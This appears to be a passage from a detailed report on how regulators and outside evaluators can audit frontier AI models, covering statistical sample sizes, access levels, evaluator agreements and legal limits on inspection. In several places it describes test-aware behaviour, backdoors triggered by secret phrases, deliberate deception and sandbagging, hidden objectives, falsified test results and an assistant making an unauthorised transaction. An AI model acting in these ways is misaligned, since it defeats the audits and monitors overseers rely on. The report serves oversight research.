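The first bracket sets the false-alarm rate and the power, the second measures how much the two rates vary by chance, and the last is the gap between them. Because the formula squares the gap, halving it to 2 percentage points (20% against 18%) raises the required sample size to about 6,000 per group.

The employer in the invented hiring case had 1,000 applicants of each sex, which was enough to detect its gap of 20% against 15%. That takes about 900 per group. If the women's rate had been 16%, an examiner with the same records would have missed the gap more than a third of the time. With 200 applicants of each sex, the examiner would miss that smaller gap about four times in five. An authority could pool records from several employers that use the same software in the same way. If it can query the software, it will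 probably need far fewer applications, because matched pairs remove most of the chance differences between applicants.

Finding rare failures takes much larger samples. If each query fails with probability p, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n clean results rule out failure rates above that level with 95% confidence. An assessor in China who found no faults in 1,000 answers could therefore rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 queries. Even at that rate, a chatbot that answers 100 million questions a day would fail 1,000 times daily.

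At one query a second, 300,000 short questions take three and a half days. If each test is instead an hour-long hacking task, 300,000 tests take 34 years one after another, or 12 and a half days with 1,000 running at once. Permission to query is therefore of little use without computing power and generous usage limits. Charnock and colleagues warn that limits on the public product can prevent examiners from getting statistically significant results.

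The calculation also assumes the queries are independent and resemble real use, so 300,000 rewordings of one question would prove little. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". If a model behaves better when it detects a test, extra queries only measure its test behaviour more precisely.

It is much easier to prove that a model can do something than that it can't. In the hidden hacking test, one successful break-in would confirm the ability the former employee described, but no number of failed attempts could fully rule it out.

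### Can data and computing power replace access?

Goyal and colleagues tested how far an auditor can trade one resource for another. They varied three things together: how much of a model's internals the auditor sees, how many queries the auditor can make, and how much computing power the auditor has. Their method works like this:

1. Choose something to detect, and collect models or answers for which the truth is already known.
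2. Train a "probe", a neural network that does the auditor's job, using only a fixed amount of each resource.
3. Score the probe on cases it has not seen.
4. Repeat this for every combination of resources, then draw contour lines through the combinations with equal scores.

An auditor can substitute data for access, or access for data, if one contour line joins a point with much access and little data to a point with little access and much data. The first level of access is the model's answer. The second is the raw score or the word probabilities behind the answer. After that come the hidden layers, where the model does its intermediate calculations, starting with the layer nearest the output.

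The researchers measured errors in the fairness task in percentage points. For the other two tasks, the score is the probability that the probe ranks a false answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Effect of more access | Effect of more data | Effect of a larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups' average results (1,650 small models) | Cuts the error by 1 to 3 points | Cuts the error by 4 to 10 points if the probe is fairly large | Cuts the error by 2 to 10 points |
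| Detect a developer's false test results (1,500 small models) | Raises the average score from 0.5 to about 0.7 | Helps up to about 100 queries per model, once some internals are visible | Little, beyond the smallest probes |
| Detect lies by a language model (four large models) | The first hidden layer adds 0.13, and each later one at most 0.01 | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 with the most data |

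The fairness result arises because a gap between two groups is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information needed to measure it. This supports the EU's decision to make source code a last resort in cases like the hiring one, provided the authority gets enough data. However, the experiment used artificial data and models with only five inputs. Measuring a gap also does not explain it, so an authority might still need the code to find the line that deducts points for a career break.

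In the test of false results, the simulated developer answered a query with the model's answer to a different input, chosen because that answer was the opposite of the real one and the model was about equally confident in it. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, however many queries it made. This is a problem whenever a company runs the test and reports the results, as Ofcom normally arranges. Ofcom can reduce the risk by watching the test. An official with a covert account also has an advantage, because the company doesn't know which queries to answer falsely.

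For the lie detection task, the researchers used recorded answers from models that had been told to either answer truthfully or deceive. The probe was given the question and the reply, but not the instruction. With 3,000 examples and no hidden layers it scored 0.90, and with 100 examples and one hidden layer it scored 0.92. Thirty times as much data almost made up for the missing layer. With both the layer and the larger dataset, it scored 0.98.

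The amount of access needed also varied between models. Probes that used only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on a model from the French company Mistral. A law that fixed one level of access for every model could therefore give examiners too little for some and more than they need for others.

With full access and the most data, the best probes' average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on other kinds, such as a model pretending not to know the answer to a dangerous question. More data often made scores on these other kinds slightly worse, perhaps because the probes learned details specific to the first kind. An examiner with all the access the law can give could therefore still lack a method that works.

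The contour maps probably overstate what an auditor could achieve, because each point shows the best of 64 runs. But a better-designed probe might achieve more with the same resources.

### Was the 2024 warning about black-box audits right?

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Charnock and colleagues cite that work as finding that black-box methods are unreliable for detecting backdoors and jailbreaks. A backdoor might make a model misbehave only when a query contains a particular phrase, and an examiner who doesn't know the phrase could send 300,000 ordinary queries without ever using it.

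Some later experiments support the argument. Charnock and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which researchers altered a model's internals and found dangerous abilities that ordinary queries had missed. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which a team with the weights and training data found a model's hidden objective and a team with only query access did not. But the successful team had the training data as well as the weights, so its success does not show how much the weights contributed.

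*Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (2026), also summarised by Goyal and colleagues, found that lie detectors that used a model's internals were only slightly better than those that did not. This result and the fairness experiment suggest that the 2024 argument holds best for behaviour that ordinary use rarely triggers, and is much weaker for faults that show up in averages.

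After an accident, the operator's logs may be more useful than the weights. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine an AI assistant at a financial advice firm that steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm can compare the logs with the instructions and documents the assistant received, and replay events using the parts of the system it controls. That could reveal a planted document or a malicious prompt. Only the model's developer can check whether somebody poisoned the training data. A regulator that sees only the outputs would have to build and study an imitation of the model, which gives much weaker evidence.

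### How could a rule describe the access required?

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to fill the gap:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal, such as a list of safety measures | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
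| AL2 | Grey-box, such as word probabilities and further training on chosen examples | Substantial, such as the methods and sample sizes of internal tests | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box, including activations | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

The levels are useful shorthand in negotiations, but an official should request model access and information separately. In the hacking case, an official would want a version of the model without safety training, which is black-box access under the proposal, and the full internal test reports, which fall under AL3. The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models are broad enough to cover both.

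Evaluators also need time to build new tests and repeat failed ones. The Code treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. During that time, the developer may change the model so much that the results no longer apply to the version it releases.

Brundage and colleagues instead grade an audit's conclusions by how much confidence they deserve, using four AI Assurance Levels. At the first level, AAL-1, which represents the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more non-public information and an examination of the company as a whole.

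The two highest levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at AAL-4, so on this account a clean audit today cannot prove that a determined developer has hidden nothing. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true, because an update can make an audit misleading within days.

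### What do evaluators get by agreement?

Outsiders now get their deepest access through agreements with developers. Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In its announcement of a similar arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, Anthropic explains that embedded evaluators can follow a model through training and speak to staff directly. An examiner with a fixed list of questions may miss decisions that staff would mention in casual conversation.

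METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

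Readers cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which kinds of evidence were missing. In its pilot with four developers earlier that year, by contrast, METR reported that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

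Anthropic describes the redactions it can require under the October arrangement as narrow. In the November assessment, which METR began before that arrangement was announced, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. A right that broad can leave the public little means of judging a report's conclusion, even if the company never vetoes a report.

Access to documents has nevertheless exposed weaknesses. In a May review, METR (2026) used non-public material and found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, was based on a private version of the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning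 threshold. Both findings concern the company's reasoning, which an examiner could not judge from the model's weights.

OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors in November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay that lasts past a model's release can matter more than a redaction, because customers will have started using the model before they read any warning.

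Access also cannot make up for a lack of reliable methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI, because there are no settled methods for measuring it. If that is right, other researchers need to see the evidence to develop better methods, and heavy redaction slows them down. An audit of selection rates doesn't have this problem, because the statistical methods are well established and anyone with the data can repeat the calculation.

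### How can a company open its model safely?

Deep access creates risks for a developer. An evaluator who sees a model's word probabilities may be able to work out parts of its design, and one who works for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge between them. Charnock and colleagues also warn that a malicious evaluator could use a version without safety training to help with a cyberattack.

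Some protections are ordinary office security, such as supervised reading rooms and accounts that expire automatically, show evaluators only what their task requires, and log each file they open. These measures take staff time, and strict rules, such as the limits on note-taking that Illinois allows, can damage the audit. Appointing one employee to deal with the evaluators reduces the burden on everyone else, but it also makes it easier for the company to delay requests.

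Evaluators can study activations or train the model further through a controlled remote connection, without holding the weights. This suits an authority in another country, but it makes the evaluators' own computers a target. METR (2026) describes two attacks on its systems that year. In March, attackers stole a key for public models and used up substantial credit. In May, other attackers probed its public-facing systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

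Newer techniques could reduce how much either side has to reveal. A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer where an evaluator can run private tests on a developer's private model. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without showing the data behind it. In principle, such a proof could tie a reported answer to a particular model and input, which would expose the kind of substitution in the experiment with false test results. Charnock and colleagues caution that these tools probably need to become more efficient before companies can use them reliably on large models, and that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time.

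Embedding people costs far more than a secure connection. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build the capacity for this work. Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluations but says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). METR took no payment for its November assessment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

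## What legal limits can block or narrow an inspection?

Few legal limits stop an AI inspection altogether. Most affect where officials can look, how they handle what they find and how long a company can delay them. The leading cases concern cartels, hotels and workplace safety, so how they apply to AI is often debatable.

### Offices and models outside the EU

The AI Act covers providers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based. Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text also covers foreign providers and deployers if someone uses their system's output in the EU. A Texas recruitment firm that uses AI to rank applicants for a Dublin employer would therefore fall under the Act.

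Article 75a, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets officials enter only premises "located in the Union". This follows a basic rule of international law. In the *Lotus* case (1927), the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. An AI Office inspector in San Francisco would need the company's consent or the help of American authorities.

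A provider outside the EU must normally appoint an authorised representative, a person or firm in the EU that carries out some of the provider's duties. The representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years and answers authorities' requests. But it may be a small compliance firm that has never seen the provider's test logs, so searching its office might produce only the file the provider chose to send.

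Officials can test a model through remote access instead of visiting the company. Remote access is a poor substitute for a visit when they want to find out what the company knew, because EU officials cannot seal rooms in California.

Officials may be able to use a European office to reach files stored abroad. In 2024 the Commission inspected the Dutch and Polish offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, in a case about foreign subsidies. It demanded access to employees' mailboxes held on servers in China. Nuctech objected that Chinese law prevented it from complying, but the president of the EU's General Court refused to suspend the demand. Nuctech lost its appeal against that refusal in March 2025.

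Those were interim rulings, and no court has yet applied them to an AI developer. The developer's best argument would be that its Dublin subsidiary does not control the parent company's research files. The Commission could reply that the parent itself sells the model in the EU and is accountable for it, wherever it stores the records.

The threat of losing the European market may persuade a company to hand over those records. It has little effect on a developer with few European customers, and the Commission cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Fines are also hard to collect abroad. The American web forum 4chan refused to answer Ofcom's requests for information and sued the regulator in Washington in August 2025. Ofcom fined it £20,000 that October.

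The Act also excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A developer could invoke this exclusion for a separate system built only for a defence ministry, but not for a public chatbot.

### Trade secrets and security

A company can't refuse a lawful request under the AI Act merely because the answer contains a trade secret. Article 78 instead requires the authorities, notified bodies and experts who receive the information to keep trade secrets and source code confidential. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing the risk and using their powers. They must protect the data against cyberattacks and delete it once they no longer need it.

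The European Commission's implementing regulation adds protection for providers of general-purpose models. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must assess the expert's information security, and it can dismiss an expert who fails to protect confidential material. But the Commission can also require a provider to justify claiming confidentiality for each document, and may treat a document as non-confidential if the provider doesn't.

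If the Commission rejects a provider's objection to disclosure, the provider gets at least a week's notice of the disclosure date. This gives the provider time to go to court, as the Court of Justice required in *AKZO Chemie v Commission* (1986), where the Commission had given a company's business secrets to a competitor that had complained about the company.

The developer's strongest objection is to giving officials a copy of the weights. If that copy were stolen, the thief could run the model indefinitely with its safeguards removed, and no court order would recover every copy. The developer could therefore argue that officials never strictly need a copy if they can study the model on the developer's computers.

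An authority can accept that point and still insist on access through a secure connection. It would have reason to request a copy of the model only if the connection were inadequate, for example because it suspected the company of substituting a different model. No court has decided whether Article 78 would allow such a request.

In the United States, trade secrets can count as property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. The Supreme Court applied this to a pesticide maker's test data in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). The government could owe compensation for disclosing data it had promised to keep secret, but not for data submitted without such a promise. A confidential inspection therefore carries less legal risk for the government than a duty to publish.

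### Can a trade agreement protect source code?

Some trade agreements stop governments from demanding source code from foreign software companies. The US-Mexico-Canada agreement does so in Article 19.16, reproduced in the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023). None of the three countries may demand source code, or algorithms expressed in it, "as a condition for the import, distribution, sale or use" of software whose owner comes from one of the other two. The ban could protect a Canadian developer from an American rule, but not an American developer from its own government.

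An exception lets a regulator or court obtain the code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". The recipient must guard against leaks, and handing over the code does not end its trade secret protection.

An investigation of one developer after an incident clearly fits the exception. A law requiring every developer to submit its code for a yearly audit before selling anything probably would not fit, because the audit would be a condition of sale and not a response to a particular case. A regulator could reply that a visit to a named company is a specific inspection even if the law schedules it every year.

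Private auditors are harder to fit within the exception, because it covers only code made available to a regulatory body. Illinois could argue that the ban does not apply to its audits, since a developer that skips one faces a penalty but can keep selling its model. No dispute panel appears to have settled either question.

The EU has a similar agreement with Singapore, in force since 1 February 2026 according to The Brussels Times' *EU-Singapore digital trade pact aims to curb data localisation demands*. The negotiated text, *Agreement on digital trade* (2024), bans the same kind of demand for source code and also covers exports. For certification, the closest equivalent to a routine audit, it provides only that the agreement's general, security and financial exceptions "may apply", not an outright exemption, so the EU would have to justify a certification rule that required source code.

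EDRi (2025), a network of digital rights groups, accepts that such agreements contain exceptions for public authorities but warns that the bans could still severely limit AI audits. The consumer organisation BEUC (2025) has a similar concern about enforcement of the AI Act.

Clearer drafting could remove much of the doubt. The EU's agreement with New Zealand, in force since May 2024, expressly preserves access for regulators and conformity assessment bodies so that they can check compliance with laws, including laws against bias, before or after sale. That wording covers routine checks much better than the word "specific" does.

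These commitments may already have shaped the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have let notified bodies see source code on a reasoned request, but the final Annex VII does not include that right. According to *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes*, internal Commission documents show that a digital trade agreement was the basis for restricting access by authorities and outside auditors. Kristina Irion, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, obtained the documents through a freedom of information request.

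Neither the North American clause nor the Singapore one mentions model weights. A regulator has the better argument that the clauses don't cover them, because training produces weights and nobody writes them as source code. A developer could argue that they are covered because weights do the work that programmers once did in code. The three North American governments could settle the point in their review of the agreement. *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade*, from the trade compliance association ICPA, lists a side letter on source code and weights as a possibility but reports finding no detailed American or Mexican proposal on digital trade.

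### When would American inspectors need a warrant?

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. The frontier AI laws of California and New York don't let officials enter offices, so for now the amendment mainly limits the inspection powers legislators could add.

In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of a plumbing and electrical firm in Idaho turned away a workplace safety inspector who had no warrant. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the inspector needed one, but it made such warrants easy to get. An agency doesn't have to suspect the particular firm of a violation if it can show that it chose the firm under a neutral plan. A schedule for inspecting every large frontier AI developer once a year would probably qualify.

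In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a city rule that made hotels show police their guest registers on demand, because an owner who refused could be jailed before anyone neutral had reviewed the demand. An AI law that fined developers for refusing immediate access could fail for the same reason. Legislators could avoid the problem by letting developers challenge a demand before any penalty applied.

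Inspectors sometimes need no warrant in "closely regulated" industries. In *Patel*, the Court counted only four it had recognised: selling liquor, dealing in firearms, mining and running car junkyards. A developer would point out that these businesses have long needed licences or followed detailed rules, whereas nobody needs a licence to train a model. The government could cite the Court's observation in the same judgment that running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to public welfare, and argue that a model that can break into defended networks plainly poses one. No court has decided whether frontier AI belongs on the list.

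The Fourth Amendment might apply even if hired private examiners carry out the inspection. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied it to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules. A developer could argue that it also covers inspections by a licensed verifier who reports to the government, although courts have not yet considered this argument.

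### Subpoenas are harder to resist

A subpoena lets the company collect the documents itself and object before handing them over, so courts apply a looser test. In *Morton Salt*, the Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate on mere suspicion that the law is being violated, "or even just because it wants assurance that it is not."

A developer is more likely to narrow a subpoena than to defeat it. It could dispute the relevance of its weights and argue that copying them would create a security risk out of proportion to their value as evidence. The FTC could respond by asking for the test reports first and examining the weights on the developer's computers if the reports proved unreliable. No court appears to have decided whether an agency can subpoena a frontier model's weights.

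A company can also argue that an investigation punishes it for its opinions. In August 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a campaign group that had criticised X, ruling that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's journalism. An AI company that had publicly opposed the administration might try the same argument, but would need evidence of retaliation.

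### Can a state make developers publish their own risks?

The First Amendment protects companies from some duties to speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts use for compelled disclosure:

| Test | When courts use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone says | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
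| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures | The duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |

Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, while most survive *Zauderer*. The choice of test can therefore decide the case.

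The main AI case concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI sued, arguing that the law forces it to speak and to reveal trade secrets (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare models, but he applied the *Central Hudson* test instead of *Zauderer*, which is easier for the government to meet. He said xAI might still win as the case developed.

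On appeal, California maintains that transparency is "an important governmental interest", according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. xAI asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to reverse Bernal's decision on 18 November. The court had not published a decision ten days later, as Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

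A ruling on climate reporting may be a guide to these limits. On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It blocked requirements to report suppliers' and customers' emissions and to publish assessments of climate-related financial risk. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court saw the risk assessments as predictions and value judgements on a politically contested subject. The ruling was preliminary, so California can still defend the blocked requirements at trial.

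On that reasoning, AB 2013 looks fairly safe from legal challenge, because a developer knows what data it used. California's frontier law, SB 53, is more vulnerable, because the risk summaries it requires are also predictions about a disputed subject. A developer could add that many companies already publish safety policies voluntarily, so the state doesn't need to compel them.

California could argue that SB 53 lets each developer write its own framework and reach its own conclusions. In a 2024 social media case, the Ninth Circuit blocked a law that made companies report on topics the state chose, but suggested that a state could require them to disclose their existing policies. No court appears to have decided whether SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act violates the First Amendment.

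Giving officials the assessments confidentially might not fully solve the problem. Another Ninth Circuit ruling blocked a California requirement that companies report on online risks to children, although the state would have kept the reports confidential. A subpoena for existing records is safer because it doesn't require the company to write anything new. If courts struck down part of SB 53, the public might lose the risk summaries, but California's attorney general could still demand the test results behind them.

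A lawsuit can pause enforcement before any judge rules on these questions, as happened in Colorado. xAI sued to challenge the state's original AI Act, arguing partly that it compelled speech, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Privacy World's *Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge paused enforcement 18 days after xAI sued.

### What rights does a company have in the EU?

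EU law protects business premises against arbitrary or disproportionate intervention, as the Court of Justice held in *Hoechst v Commission* (1989), a case about a chemical company that refused to admit competition inspectors. Article 75a applies the same standard. A developer could argue that an inspection was disproportionate because officials should have sent a letter first. The AI Office's best reply would be evidence that the company might delete the records if warned.

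The AI Office would also need to document the grounds for its suspicion. In 2023 the Court of Justice annulled inspections of the French supermarket groups Casino and Intermarché because the Commission had not properly recorded the supplier interviews that prompted them. If a former employee reported an AI developer, officials should therefore record any interview with that person before planning an inspection.

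Legal privilege is narrower under EU law than many American companies expect. Under *AM&S Europe v Commission* (1982), it covers an independent lawyer's advice connected with a company's rights of defence, provided the lawyer is entitled to practise in Europe. In *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2010), the Court refused to extend it to in-house lawyers. Inspectors in Dublin could therefore read an email from a developer's in-house lawyers in San Francisco, although American law might protect it. Both rulings came in competition cases, and no court has decided whether the same limits apply under the AI Act. The developer could argue for broader privilege, while the Commission would say that the reasons for the limits are the same.

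Neither system lets a company hide an ordinary test report by sending it to a lawyer. In 2020 an American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report its lawyers had commissioned on a data breach, because the bank would have needed a similar report anyway. A developer that tests every model before release would face the same objection.

Companies in the EU also have a limited right not to incriminate themselves. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the Court held that a company suspected of joining a cartel had to supply documents and facts, even damaging ones, but did not have to admit an infringement. American companies have no such privilege under the Fifth Amendment, although individuals do.

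In the hypothetical case of the hidden hacking test, the Commission could demand every test result and ask who decided to leave one out of the system card. It could not make the developer say whether the omission broke the AI Act. The developer might also refuse an order to open its model for testing, arguing that this would force it to help create new evidence against itself.

The Commission could rely on *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), in which the European Court of Human Rights distinguished forced statements from material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as a blood sample. A model's weights exist before any official asks for them, so they seem closer to the blood sample. But the answers a model gives under test are new, and no court has yet decided whether they count as the company's own statements.
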